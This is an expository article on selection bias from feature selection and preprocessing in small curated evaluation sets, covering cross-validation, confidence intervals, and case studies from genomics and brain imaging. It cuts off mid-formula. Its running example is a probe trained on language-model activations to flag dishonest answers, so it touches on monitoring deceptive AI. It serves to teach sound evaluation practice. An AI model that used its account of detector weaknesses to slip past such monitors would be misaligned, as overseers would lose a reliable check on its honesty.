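# Selection bias from filtering and feature selection on small curated evaluation sets

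## What a reported score measures

A performance score summarises how well a prediction system did on test cases with known answers. People mostly read it as a forecast. If a diagnostic model classified 80% of its test patients correctly, a hospital that buys it expects about the same accuracy on future patients. Selection bias is a systematic error in that forecast, and it can occur even when the score is calculated correctly. It arises when a choice about the system or the test set depends on the test cases themselves. For instance, developers might pick the input variables that best separate the test patients, or drop patients whose records are hard to interpret.

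The problem is worst in small evaluation sets that are curated, meaning that their makers wrote, chose or filtered the cases instead of sampling them at random from use. Such sets are common where labels are expensive. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) found a median sample size of 89 across 642 brain-imaging studies. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) describe a move in language-model evaluation from benchmarks with thousands of questions to specialised ones with tens or hundreds per task. One of their examples, a collection of 510 annotated legal contracts, cost an estimated $2 million to label.

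### A detector built from 100 transcripts

Suppose a team wants to detect dishonest answers from a language model. It collects 100 transcripts, each containing a question and the model's answer, and marks 50 answers as dishonest and 50 as honest. Each transcript is a case, and the team's verdict is its label, positive for dishonest and negative for honest. While producing text, a language model computes large arrays of intermediate numbers, called activations, and the team saves 4,096 of them for each transcript. Each of the 4,096 is a feature, an input variable that may or may not carry information about honesty.

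The team trains a probe on these features. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and flags the answer as dishonest if the sum passes a threshold. Training adjusts the weights to match the labels. With 4,096 weights and only 100 labels, a perfect fit is almost always possible, even if the labels were assigned at random. Accuracy on the training cases is therefore almost no evidence of accuracy on new ones.

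The usual remedy is a training and test split, in which the team fits the probe on 80 transcripts and scores it on the other 20. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) reserves the word "test" for data that play no role in development. It counts every operation that learns from the data as development, including scaling features, selecting features and choosing the threshold. A team therefore needs a third portion of the data to compare several versions of its probe.

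Twenty test cases are very few, so teams with small sets often use cross-validation. Here the team splits the 100 transcripts into five folds of 20, each with ten dishonest and ten honest answers. It trains a probe on four folds, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been the test fold once. Every transcript then has a score from a probe that did not train on it, and the reporting sample (the cases on which the team computes its published score) is all 100 transcripts.

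Suppose the five probes together flag 42 of the 50 dishonest answers and 12 of the 50 honest ones. Accuracy is the share of all cases classified correctly, here (42 + 38)/100 = 80%. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases flagged, here 42/50 = 84%. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases flagged, here 12/50 = 24%.

Moving the threshold changes all of these figures but not the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each fold has 10 × 10 = 100 such pairs. If 440 of the 500 pairs in the five folds are in the right order, the AUROC is 0.88. The team compares pairs within folds because scores from two separately trained probes may not be on the same scale.

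### The reported score, the fresh-sample score and the score in use

The team publishes its 80%. Call this reported score R. A reader who wants to know how good the detector is may have either of two other quantities in mind:

- C is the expected score of the same fitted system on fresh cases curated in the same way. Imagine the team writing new transcripts without end, under the same instructions, labelling rules and filters, and averaging the detector's results over all of them.
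- D is the expected score of that system on deployment cases, drawn from the mix that it meets when it is in use (the deployment distribution).

Adding and subtracting C gives an identity that holds for any system and any evaluation set:

**R − D = (R − C) + (C − D)**

The first bracket is the realised error of the report, which is the published score minus what the same system would score on fresh curated cases. The optimism is the expected value of this error over all the sets of 100 cases the team might have collected and everything it would then have done with them. The second bracket is the shift gap. If, for example, R is 80%, C is 74% and D is 65%, the report overstates performance in use by 15 points, 6 from the first bracket and 9 from the second. Either bracket can be negative. Makers who fill a set with unusually hard cases can push C below D, and a shift gap of −6 would cancel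 a realised error of +6.

A clean split deals only with the first bracket. If no information from the test transcripts reached the probe, the optimism of a single split is zero and R − C is due only to chance. But the test transcripts come from the same makers, prompts and filters as the training transcripts. Random splitting spreads the makers' habits evenly over both parts, so both differ from real conversations in the same ways, and the split cannot reveal those differences. Repeating the split doesn't help either because, as Baygin and colleagues point out, repetition makes the estimate vary less around its target even when the target is the wrong one.

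The identity has a precedent in image classification. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. They divided the change in error into an adaptivity gap (the effect of tuning models on the old test set), a distribution gap (the effect of differences between the old and new kinds of image), and a generalization gap (the sampling error of the new set). Because they used error rates, their signs are the opposite of those for accuracy.

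On ImageNet, the models lost 11 to 14 points. Recht and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the distribution gap, because each point of accuracy gained on the old test set went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If years of tuning on the old set had caused the loss, later models, which followed more of that tuning, should have gained little on the new images. The new set was itself curated, so this gap is not C − D. But a careful team followed the published protocol and still ended up with harder images. This shows that "curated in the same way" is hard to achieve exactly, and that a real replication only approximates C.

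The phrase "the same fitted system" also needs care when R comes from cross-validation, because the five rounds produce five probes and the team will probably use none of them. It will probably use a sixth, trained on all 100 transcripts. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) says that cross-validation evaluates a "modeling strategy" and not one fitted model.

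In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved a precise version of this for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise. Once the feature values are fixed, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. It instead estimates the average error of models trained on many datasets of that size. The team's 80% therefore estimates how well its recipe performs on average, more than how well its sixth probe performs. The estimate may be slightly pessimistic, because the first five probes were each trained on 80 cases and the sixth on 100.

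### Sampling error in small sets

Even if the team does everything cleanly and tests one fixed probe, R will still differ from C, because another 100 transcripts would have given a different count. Estimating the size of this difference requires treating the transcripts as draws from a larger pool. Miller (2024) makes this assumption explicit for language-model benchmarks in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calling the pool a "super-population" of questions. If the cases are independent, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, and an observed accuracy p on n cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80% accuracy on 100 cases, that is 4 percentage points.

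*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary, it separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of similar questions. These correspond closely to R and C. A fixed probe scores the same 80% every time it is run on the same 100 transcripts, so its benchmark accuracy has no uncertainty. The interval reflects how much the score might have differed if the team had written a different 100 transcripts.

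The table gives 95% intervals for an observed accuracy of 80%, calculated with three standard methods.

| Cases | Correct | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact (Clopper–Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 62.5–97.5% | 58.4–91.9% | 56.3–94.3% |
| 50 | 40 | 68.9–91.1% | 67.0–88.8% | 66.3–90.0% |
| 100 | 80 | 72.2–87.8% | 71.1–86.7% | 70.8–87.3% |
| 500 | 400 | 76.5–83.5% | 76.3–83.3% | 76.2–83.4% |

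With 100 cases, the interval is about 16 points wide, and halving that width takes roughly four times as many cases. The 20 cases in the single split are barely enough to distinguish a good detector from random guessing.

The normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is the best known of the three methods but the worst at small n. It computes the standard error from the observed score, so a probe that gets 20 out of 20 right has an interval of zero width. Wilson's method, which finds the true accuracies compatible with the observed count, gives 83.9% to 100% in that case, and the exact method gives 83.2% to 100%.

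Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the textbook rules for when the normal interval is safe are misleading, and recommended Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for small n. Bowyer and colleagues reached a similar view by simulating benchmark results with a known true accuracy. At n = 100, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer cases. Miller recommends the normal formula for evaluations with a large number of questions, so the disagreement is about how many questions are enough.

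The exact interval is guaranteed to contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. It is wider as a result, and Bowyer and colleagues consider it over-conservative. Their Bayesian alternative starts by assuming that all accuracies are equally likely, then updates this to a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + correct and 1 + wrong. For 80 out of 100 that is Beta(81, 21), whose central 95% runs from 71.1% to 86.7%, the same as Wilson's interval to the first decimal. A team that must avoid overstating its certainty has reason to use the exact interval, and otherwise either of the narrower two will do.

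All these figures assume independent cases, but the cases in real sets are often related. If the team wrote 20 scenarios and five versions of each, its 100 transcripts hold less information than 100 independent ones. Baygin and colleagues approximate the effective sample size as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 100 transcripts are equivalent to about 33 independent ones, and a margin of error of 8 points grows to nearly 14. Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage.

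Sensitivity is also calculated from fewer answers than accuracy, since it counts only the dishonest ones. The detector's sensitivity of 84% is calculated from 50 dishonest answers and has a 95% Wilson interval of 71.5% to 91.7%.

Cross-validation adds another difficulty because it uses every case for both training and testing, so the errors in different folds are correlated. Bates and colleagues simulated a classifier with 90 cases and 1,000 features, proportions close to the probe's. Intervals meant to miss the true value 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate. Varoquaux compared the binomial error expected in theory with the error of cross-validation in practice. For 100 independent cases and a true accuracy of 75%, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the binomial lie about 7 points either side of the truth, while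 cross-validation on real brain-imaging data erred by 10 points or more.

### Random error and selection

The table covers only scatter around the right value. If C is 74%, reports from sets of 100 without selection will fall on both sides of 74%, and a properly computed interval is wide enough to allow for this. Selection shifts the centre of the scatter, and none of the interval formulas above accounts for choices made before scoring. Suppose the team's choices favour the 100 transcripts at hand, so that reports scatter around 80% while C stays at 74%. The team's Wilson interval is no wider than before, and if the scatter is still binomial, it contains 74% in only about 73% of reports. With 500 cases and the same six-point lift, it does so in about 12%.

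In practice the lift usually shrinks as n grows, because selection exploits random error, which is large in a set of 50 or 100 cases. The wide intervals are therefore also a rough guide to how much selection can raise the score.

Selection on the reporting sample is a different problem from pretraining contamination, in which test items leak into the language model's training data. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes contamination as a common hazard with public test sets. Selection works through the developers' choices, so it can inflate a detector's score even when the underlying language model was never trained on any test items.

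## Choosing features with the labels of the evaluation cases

The team with 100 transcripts has 4,096 activations for each of them. A probe that reads only 50 would be easier to interpret and has fewer weights to fit, so the team turns to feature selection, which means keeping some input variables and discarding the rest. An obvious procedure has three steps:

1. Calculate the correlation of each activation with the labels (dishonest = 1, honest = 0) across all 100 transcripts.
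2. Keep the 50 activations with the highest correlations.
3. Run five-fold cross-validation on a probe that uses only those 50.

In step 1, the team chose which activations the probe would read based partly on the labels of the test transcripts, so it kept activations that it already knew fit the test cases. Step 3 doesn't correct for this, even though no probe trains on its own test transcripts. Cross-validation corrects only for the steps that the team repeats in every fold, and here the team only refits the weights.

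### High accuracy from pure noise

A standard textbook simulation measures this bias on 50 cases in two equal classes, with 5,000 features that are random numbers unrelated to the class. Any classifier will therefore be wrong on half of new cases. The simulation keeps the 100 features that correlate best with the labels over all 50 cases, then cross-validates a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test case the label of the most similar training case. Over 50 repetitions, the average cross-validated error was 3%. R therefore averages 97% accuracy while C is 50%, an optimism of 47 points.

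The explanation starts with a single noise feature. Its correlation with the labels is zero in the long run, but in a sample of n cases it scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.14 for 50 cases. With 5,000 features, a few will land far from zero by luck. The largest of p independent normal draws lies roughly √(2 ln p) standard deviations above the mean, so the largest noise correlation is roughly

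**r_max ≈ √(2 ln(p) / n)**

For n = 50 and p = 5,000, the approximation gives √(2 × 8.52/50) = 0.58. This is somewhat too high at this size, since an exact calculation puts the median of the largest correlation at about 0.49, but the approximation correctly shows how the problem depends on n and p.

The other 99 features are less extreme. The weakest of the 100 has a correlation of about 0.29 and the average is about 0.34, so a typical kept feature differs between the two classes by about 0.7 standard deviations. That signal is weak in one feature but adds up over 100. If a rule sums the kept features, the difference between the class averages grows 100-fold, to 70, while the standard deviation of the sum grows only by a factor of √100, to 10. The two classes then lie 7 standard deviations apart and hardly overlap. The nearest-neighbour classifier uses the same signal less efficiently, which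 is why its error was 3% instead of practically zero.

Holding out a fold after selecting the features doesn't help, because the false signal is present in every part of the sample. In one run of the simulation, the 100 kept features had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the labels of ten randomly chosen cases. When those ten cases were excluded from feature selection, the average was about zero.

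### The effect of cases, features and features kept

The formula takes the logarithm of p but not of n, so the number of cases matters much more than the number of features. With 50 cases, going from 500 features to 50,000 raises the largest noise correlation from 0.50 to 0.66. With 5,000 features, going from 50 cases to 500 lowers it from 0.58 to 0.18. The largest noise correlation for the team's 100 transcripts and 4,096 activations is 0.41.

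The number of features kept has a less obvious effect. The summing rule makes this effect easy to calculate because it has no weights to fit, so its score is the same with or without cross-validation. The table gives the rule's approximate error on the reporting sample when it sums the best of 5,000 independent noise features. The true error is 50% in every cell.

| Cases | 1 feature kept | 10 kept | 100 kept |
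|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 35% | 15% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 43% | 33% | 14% |
| 5,000 | 48% | 44% | 37% |

A shorter list is therefore less misleading here, although each feature on it has a more inflated correlation. A team that keeps all 5,000 features has selected nothing, so the bias disappears. The bias thus first rises and then falls as the list gets longer. A large sample does not fully remove the bias. With 5,000 cases, more than most curated sets have, the rule still appears to be right 63% of the time on pure noise.

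### Gene-expression studies

The error first drew wide attention in cancer research. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in one tissue sample, and early studies covered only a few dozen patients. The best-known critique is a 2002 paper by Christophe Ambroise and Geoffrey McLachlan. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a section of an online textbook, summarises the setting as fewer than 100 samples with 2,000 to 7,000 genes. Researchers had originally selected genes using all the samples and then run leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each fold is a single case. They reported error rates very close to zero, but the error was 15 to 20 percentage points higher on samples that had played no part in the selection. In the dataset with the most genes per sample, the procedure could still reach zero error after the class labels had been scrambled, which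 is consistent with the noise simulation.

*Very Important Pool (VIP) genes*, a later paper on gene selection, credits Ambroise and McLachlan and Simon and colleagues (2003) with describing the use of evaluation labels to choose features as the most severe form of selection bias. It also describes a milder form, in which a team builds several gene lists from the training samples alone but uses the validation samples to pick the best list. Chance inflates the results less in this case because the team is choosing among a few lists rather than thousands of genes.

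The clearest figures come from a breast cancer study by van 't Veer and colleagues (2002), who proposed a 70-gene signature for predicting whether a tumour would spread. McLachlan, Chevelu and Zhu (2008), in *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data*, re-analysed 78 of the patients with 5,422 genes each; 44 patients had stayed free of metastases for more than five years and 34 had not. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which places a boundary as far as possible from the nearest cases of either class. To select genes, McLachlan and colleagues fitted the classifier to all 5,422, dropped the genes with the smallest weights, refitted it, and went on halving the list.

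They then estimated the error of each list twice with ten-fold cross-validation. Let T be the full sample, T₋ₖ the sample without fold k, and S(·) the list of genes that the procedure selects from whatever data it is given. For a patient x in fold k, the two predictions are:

- internal: f(x; T₋ₖ, S(T)), a classifier trained without fold k on genes selected with it;
- external: f(x; T₋ₖ, S(T₋ₖ)), a classifier trained without fold k on genes also selected without it.

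| Genes kept | Internal error | External error | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 40% | 12 |
| 4 | 21% | 42% | 21 |
| 8 | 15% | 29% | 14 |
| 32 | 12% | 38% | 26 |
| 64 | 10% | 33% | 23 |
| 256 | 17% | 29% | 12 |
| 1,024 | 19% | 32% | 13 |
| 4,096 | 31% | 37% | 6 |
| 5,422 (all) | 37% | 37% | 0 |

With 64 genes, the internal estimate corresponds to 8 wrong predictions out of 78 and the external estimate to 26. Predicting a good outcome for every patient would be wrong for 34 of them, or 44%. The test therefore appears accurate enough that it might change treatment by the internal estimate, but only modestly better than no test by the external one. The two estimates are equal when the classifier uses every gene, and they differ most for gene lists of intermediate length.

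Reporting only the lowest error in the external column introduces a separate bias. That error is 29%, but a second layer of cross-validation, which also repeats the choice of list length, gave 37%.

A later team can inherit the bias even if it does its own selection correctly. McLachlan and colleagues repeated the analysis starting from only the 70 published genes and redid their own selection inside every fold. The estimated error with all 70 genes was 23%, but it rose to 32% when they also redid the choice of the 70 from the full set inside every fold. The first estimate was biased because the 70 genes had already been chosen using the same patients' labels. A later team can't correct for this if the data for the discarded genes are no longer available. A team would have the same problem if it took a published list of "honesty" activations and tested it on the transcripts from which the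 list came.

In-fold selection also fails when the labels themselves come from the features. A follow-up study of 295 breast tumours had sorted patients into good and poor prognosis partly by their gene signatures instead of by their later outcomes. McLachlan and colleagues got external errors as low as 14% using those classes as labels, but the lowest was 26% for the 240 patients whose outcomes were known. They did not think the smaller sample could account for the difference.

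### Brain imaging

Gene-expression data are an extreme case, with few patients, many features and a moderate signal. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, measured the same error over a wider range of conditions. They use "data leakage" for any route by which information about test cases reaches a model during training. Each person's features were the strengths of the 35,778 connections between 268 brain regions. The models used 5% of these features to predict age, score on a reasoning test, and score on a questionnaire about attention problems. Performance was the correlation r between predicted and actual values.

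In a dataset of between 424 and 605 young people, the results with selection inside and outside the folds were as follows.

| Predicted quantity | r, selection inside the folds | Increase from selecting on all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Matrix reasoning | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.47 |

The correct procedure showed no ability to predict attention problems, while the leaky one produced a correlation of 0.48, which many readers would take for a real discovery. Leakage made almost no difference to the prediction of age. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest that a model captures a strong association with or without leakage. Chance also has less effect on the selection when the signal is strong, because the useful connections rank near the top whether or not the test cases are included.

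There is no standard deduction for correcting a published score for leaky selection, since the right deduction here ranges from 0.03 to 0.47 within one dataset and one method. It is largest where the true performance is worst.

Inflation was lower with a larger sample, as the formula predicts. If all connections were independent, the largest noise correlation would be about 0.2 for 500 people and 0.05 for 7,900. Across four datasets, the inflation ranged from 0.03 to 0.52 and was smallest in the largest dataset, which had about 7,900 children. When Rosenblatt and colleagues cut that dataset down to random samples of 400, the inflation for the reasoning test was between 0.17 and 0.67, even after taking the median over ten repeated cross-validations. The large sample had therefore been limiting the bias, rather than anything particular to the children or the scanners.

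The change in score also depended on the model. With one simpler method common in this field, it ranged from −0.04 to +0.39, so in at least one setting the leaky score was slightly lower than the correct one. Leakage also changed the models' weights, which had a median correlation of only 0.39 to 0.72 with those of the correct models. A reader who used the leaky weights to learn which brain connections matter would be partly misled even for age, where the score was almost right.

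Rosenblatt and colleagues cite a 2017 study of suicidal thoughts in young people that gathered 254 citations. A re-analysis found that its model had no predictive power once features were selected properly, and the study has since been retracted. Rosenblatt and colleagues also describe a version of the error that is easier to miss because the researchers may not think of it as feature selection. A researcher first tests which brain networks differ between patients and controls in the whole dataset, perhaps for a separate part of the paper, and later builds a classifier from those networks.

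### Selection inside every training fold

The correction is to treat selection as part of training. For the 100 transcripts, the team would:

1. divide the transcripts into five folds before looking at any relation between activations and labels;
2. set one fold aside, calculate the 4,096 correlations on the other 80 transcripts, and keep the best 50 activations;
3. train the probe on those 80 transcripts and those 50 activations, and test it on the 20 it set aside;
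4. repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other four folds, with a fresh selection each time;
5. run the selection and training once more on all 100 transcripts to get the probe it will actually use.

This produces five lists of activations during testing and a sixth for the final probe. The lists will differ, but this is not a flaw, because the score evaluates the team's method, which now includes selecting the activations.

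Repeating the feature selection in every fold is enough to prevent this bias, though some researchers have doubted it. They argue that a feature that happens to separate the whole sample will also separate any four-fifths of it and the remaining fifth, so even correct cross-validation must underestimate the error. The textbook that contains the noise simulation tests this argument with 20 cases, 500 noise features and a classifier that uses only the single best feature. Over 50 simulated datasets, the average error was about 50%, which is the true error rate. The argument overlooks that the classifier has to choose its feature and threshold again in every fold, and the noise feature that looks best on 16 cases has no advantage on the other four.

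The requirement covers every step that uses the labels. The usual textbook advice is that steps that ignore the labels, such as dropping activations that hardly vary, are safe without it, but *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) challenges this.

### Shuffling the labels

A complex pipeline can leak in places its builders overlooked, so it is useful to check the whole pipeline at once. The team randomly shuffles the 100 labels, which destroys any real relation between activations and honesty, then reruns every step from the raw activations to the final score. It repeats this a few hundred times. If nothing leaks, the scores should average about 50% accuracy, or an AUROC of 0.5. With 100 cases, single runs will vary by 5 points or more, so one shuffle is weak evidence, but an average of 85% can only come from a leak. The same check exposed the gene-expression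 analysis, which had zero error on scrambled labels.

The check can detect the leak only if the labels are shuffled before the features are selected. Suppose the team selects its 50 activations with the true labels, then shuffles the labels and reruns only the cross-validation. The activations were chosen to fit the true labels, not the shuffled ones, so the score drops to 50% and the leaky pipeline passes. The check also can't detect leakage in an inherited list, such as the 70 published genes, because no one can rerun the selection without the original features.

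The shuffled scores also provide a significance test. If 3 of 200 shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 0.02. This comparison is valid even for a leaky pipeline, since the leak raises both the real and the shuffled scores. But a team shouldn't subtract the average inflation on shuffled labels from its real score, because the inflation shrinks as the signal gets stronger. In the brain-imaging results, it was nearly 0.5 where there was no signal and 0.03 where the signal was strong, so the subtraction would lower a good detector's score by much more than the leak had raised it.

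### Unstable feature lists

In-fold selection removes this source of optimism from the score. The selected features can still be poor ones, and a small sample often cannot tell good features from bad. Kuncheva, Matthews and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Selection from High-Dimensional Data with Very Low Sample Size*, calculated how many cases it takes to choose between just two features, one of which classifies 85% of cases correctly on its own and the other 80%. Their formula, based on a standard test for paired proportions, is

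**N = 3.84 × (p₁ + p₂ − 2d) / (p₁ − p₂)²**

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, d is the probability that both features are right about the same case, and 3.84 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. If the two features make their mistakes independently, d is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 and N is about 446. If they agree as much as possible, so that the better feature is right whenever the other one is, N falls to 77.

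Even these numbers are low, because at that N the expected difference only just reaches the threshold, and a team would detect it about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five means replacing 3.84 with 7.85 in the formula, which gives about 910 cases for independent features. The team with 100 transcripts has to make such choices among 4,096 activations.

In a second demonstration, Kuncheva and colleagues took 20 cases from a public dataset of sonar signals, ranked its 60 features, and tried all 1,023 combinations of the top ten. They measured the true error on the remaining 188 cases. The combination that did best under leave-one-out cross-validation had an estimated error of 5% and a true error of 39%. A different combination did best under a smoothed version of the estimate, which uses the classifier's probabilities instead of counting mistakes. Its estimated error was 7% and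 its true error was 35%. Across all 1,023 combinations, the estimated error had no visible relation to the true error.

Part of that gap is optimistic bias from using the same 20 cases to rank the features and evaluate the combinations. Outer cross-validation would have given an error estimate close to the true 35% or 39%. But it would not have helped the team find the best combination, whose true error was 28%, because the search inside each fold has to rely on the same uninformative estimates.

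Feature lists from small samples are also hard to reproduce. Kuncheva and colleagues recount that the gene lists several research groups published for predicting the course of the same types of cancer had very few genes in common. Ein-Dor and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that even moderate agreement between lists would require thousands of patients, although others have disputed the model's assumptions about the distribution of the data. McLachlan and colleagues report, from the same line of work, that the breast-cancer data contain several different sets of 70 genes that predict equally well. A list can therefore be useful for prediction but almost worthless as evidence about which genes, or which activations, are involved.

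Kuncheva and colleagues then tested whether selection was worth doing. On 20 datasets, nearly all of them real, they selected features using only ten cases per class and tested the resulting classifiers on the rest. They compared 217 combinations of classifier, ranking method and selection scheme. The best two used a linear classifier on all the features and were significantly better than the other 215. Selection helped some other classifiers, such as nearest-neighbour, which did best with the top 20 features. Ten cases per class is a deliberately extreme setting, so the result is weaker evidence for a sample of 100. But it suggests that a team with a linear probe should first try it on all 4,096 activations, with some penalty on large weights, which also avoids this selection bias.

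### How common the error is

The largest count comes from Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running survey by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Its May 2024 table lists 41 papers from 30 fields that found leakage in published research, affecting 648 studies in total. The 648 covers every kind of leakage, including studies with no test set, duplicate cases in training and test data, and features that give away the answer, though people sometimes quote it as a count of one mistake.

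Feature selection on training and test data together is the only problem listed for 72 of the 648 studies: 48 of 71 reviewed in clinical epidemiology, 23 of 41 in genomics, and one in neuropsychiatry. For another 87, including 39 of 50 radiology papers, the table lists it alongside other problems and does not show how many made this mistake. Between 11% and 25% of all affected studies therefore made it.

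These figures do not give a rate for science as a whole, because the reviews cover fields where somebody suspected a problem, and reviewers who find nothing have less to publish. Rosenblatt and colleagues think that leaky feature selection is probably rare in brain imaging, while Kuncheva and colleagues write that the correct protocol has still not been widely adopted, probably because of the computation it requires. Both could be right about different fields. More than half of the papers reviewed in clinical epidemiology, and more than half in genomics, made this mistake, so it is not limited to careless outsiders.

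Research on feature selection also tends to evaluate new methods favourably. In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) examined 28 studies from 1994 to 2025 on filter methods, which rank features by a statistic such as correlation before any classifier is trained. Most of the studies proposed a new method, and on average the new methods beat every competitor on 78% of the datasets reported. The average was 100% in studies from before 2010, which used an average of 3.4 datasets and 2.6 competing methods, and 68.5% in studies from the 2020s, which used an average of 11 datasets and 7.7 competing methods.

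Ebiele and colleagues ask whether the choice of tests helped to produce these wins. A researcher with enough computing power can try many datasets and publish those on which the new method does well. Ebiele and colleagues found that the numbers of datasets, competitors and new methods together explain 33% of the variation in win rates. This is modest evidence that the choice of tests mattered, because with so few studies, three unrelated variables would explain about 12% of the variation by chance. The win rates are also somewhat inflated, since they count each study's most favourable configuration.

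The comparison with a classifier that used every feature may matter more to someone deciding whether to select features at all. Only six of the 28 studies have a result for this comparison. In those six, the new method did better on about 74% of datasets on average.

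## Preprocessing that uses no labels

Before training a probe, the team with 100 transcripts will probably preprocess its data, using steps such as rescaling each activation, filling in missing values (imputation), dropping activations that hardly vary, or compressing the 4,096 activations into a few summary numbers. None of these steps uses the labels that mark which answers are dishonest. The textbook argument is that they are safe to run outside the folds because a step that ignores the labels cannot favour features that happen to fit the test labels.

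This argument holds when activations and labels are unrelated. If the classes are also balanced, accuracy averages 50% however the team prepares the activations, so shuffling the labels cannot reveal a problem with these steps. But when there is a real signal, the score can be too high or too low, as Amit Moscovich and Saharon Rosset show in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*.

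### Test cases that helped to fit the transformation

Cross-validation relies on test cases being exchangeable with new ones, meaning that swapping a test case for a new case would not change the expected result. Fitting a transformation to all the cases breaks this exchangeability, because the test case influenced the transformation and the new case did not.

Centring is the simplest example. Suppose one activation has variance σ², and the team subtracts its mean over all N transcripts. The test case pulls that mean slightly towards itself, so its variance after centring is σ²(1 − 1/N). A new case did not contribute to the mean, so its variance after centring is σ²(1 + 1/N). With 100 transcripts, the variances are 0.99σ² and 1.01σ², a difference that would affect hardly any classifier.

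Moscovich and Rosset define the bias for any such step. Let T be the transformation fitted to the features of the training and test cases together, and f the predictor trained on the transformed training cases. Then

**bias = E[loss on a test case − loss on a new case]**

where both cases go through the same T and the same f. Loss measures error, so a positive bias makes the system look worse than it is. Baygin and colleagues point out that the reading reverses when the score is an accuracy. A positive bias here is thus negative optimism.

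### Keeping the features that vary most

Moscovich and Rosset's main example is a variance filter followed by linear regression. In one simulation, they multiplied five of the 100 features by 5 so that those five vary more and influence the outcome more. The filter keeps the ten features with the highest variance over the training and test cases together, and the regression then trains on 20 to 60 cases. A larger version has 1,000 features and keeps 100. In both, the average test error over 100,000 runs was higher than the true error, so including the test cases in the filtering made the model look worse than it was.

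A feature can pass the filter because of a few extreme values, some of which belong to test cases. The test cases therefore have more extreme values on the kept features than new cases do. Any error in a regression weight is multiplied by those values, which increases the test error.

To find the size of the effect, Moscovich and Rosset reduce the problem to p independent, normally distributed features with variance 1. The outcome is a weighted sum of all of them, without noise, and the filter keeps only the feature with the largest sum of squares. The bias in mean squared error is then

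**bias = E[((p − 1) · ρ² · A/B − 1) · (x² − 1)]**

where x is a test case's value on the kept feature, ρ is the correlation between the kept feature and any other one in the training cases, and A and B are the training sums of squares of the other feature and the kept one. The factor (x² − 1) would average zero for a new case but is positive on average for a test case. The other factor has two parts that work against each other. Extreme values magnify the error in the estimated weight, but they also enlarge the part of the outcome that the kept feature predicts correctly, which is the −1.

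ρ² averages 1/n, where n is the number of training cases, so the error in the weight dominates only when n is small compared with p. The table gives approximate values from the formula for 50 features and equal numbers of training and test cases. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 50.

| Training cases | Reported error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.6 | 54.7 |
| 10 | 54.2 | 52.0 |
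| 20 | 51.1 | 50.6 |
| 40 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| 100 | 49.3 | 49.4 |

The reported result is too pessimistic by 16% with five training cases, about right with 40, and very slightly too optimistic with 100. Moscovich and Rosset prove that this bias goes to zero as n grows with p fixed, and that it grows without limit, roughly as p/n, as p grows with n fixed. However, the variance of the outcome here is also p, so as a share of that variance the bias approaches 1/n, or just over 1% for 80 training cases.

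A variance filter does little harm if it would keep the same features for any sample of cases. Moscovich and Rosset tested this with a public dataset of superconductors described by chemical properties on very different scales. In 995 of 1,000 random draws of 20 chemicals, the filter chose the same ten properties, so they expect almost no bias there. They did find a bias after standardising each property to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the full dataset. But this test is unfavourable to the filter, because when the full-dataset variances are equal, only chance differences within the sample determine which properties it keeps.

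### Merging rare categories

Preprocessing that uses no labels can also make a model look much better than it is. Suppose each case belongs to one of C equally common categories, and a model predicts a case's numerical outcome by averaging the training outcomes in its category. An average based on one case is unreliable, so the analyst merges all categories with a single case into a "rare" group, for which the model predicts zero. The true category means vary around zero with variance 1, and outcomes vary around their category mean with variance σ².

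Now the analyst merges the categories first and runs leave-one-out cross-validation afterwards. Consider a test case that shares its category with exactly one training case. The test case itself brings the count to two, so the category survives and the model predicts the one training outcome, with an expected squared error of 2σ². If a new case shares its category with only one case in the whole dataset, that category was merged, so the model predicts zero, with an expected squared error of 1 + σ². The difference is σ² − 1. Moscovich and Rosset work out the noise-free version, and their general error formula extends it to

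**bias = (σ² − 1) · (n/C) · (1 − 1/C)ⁿ**

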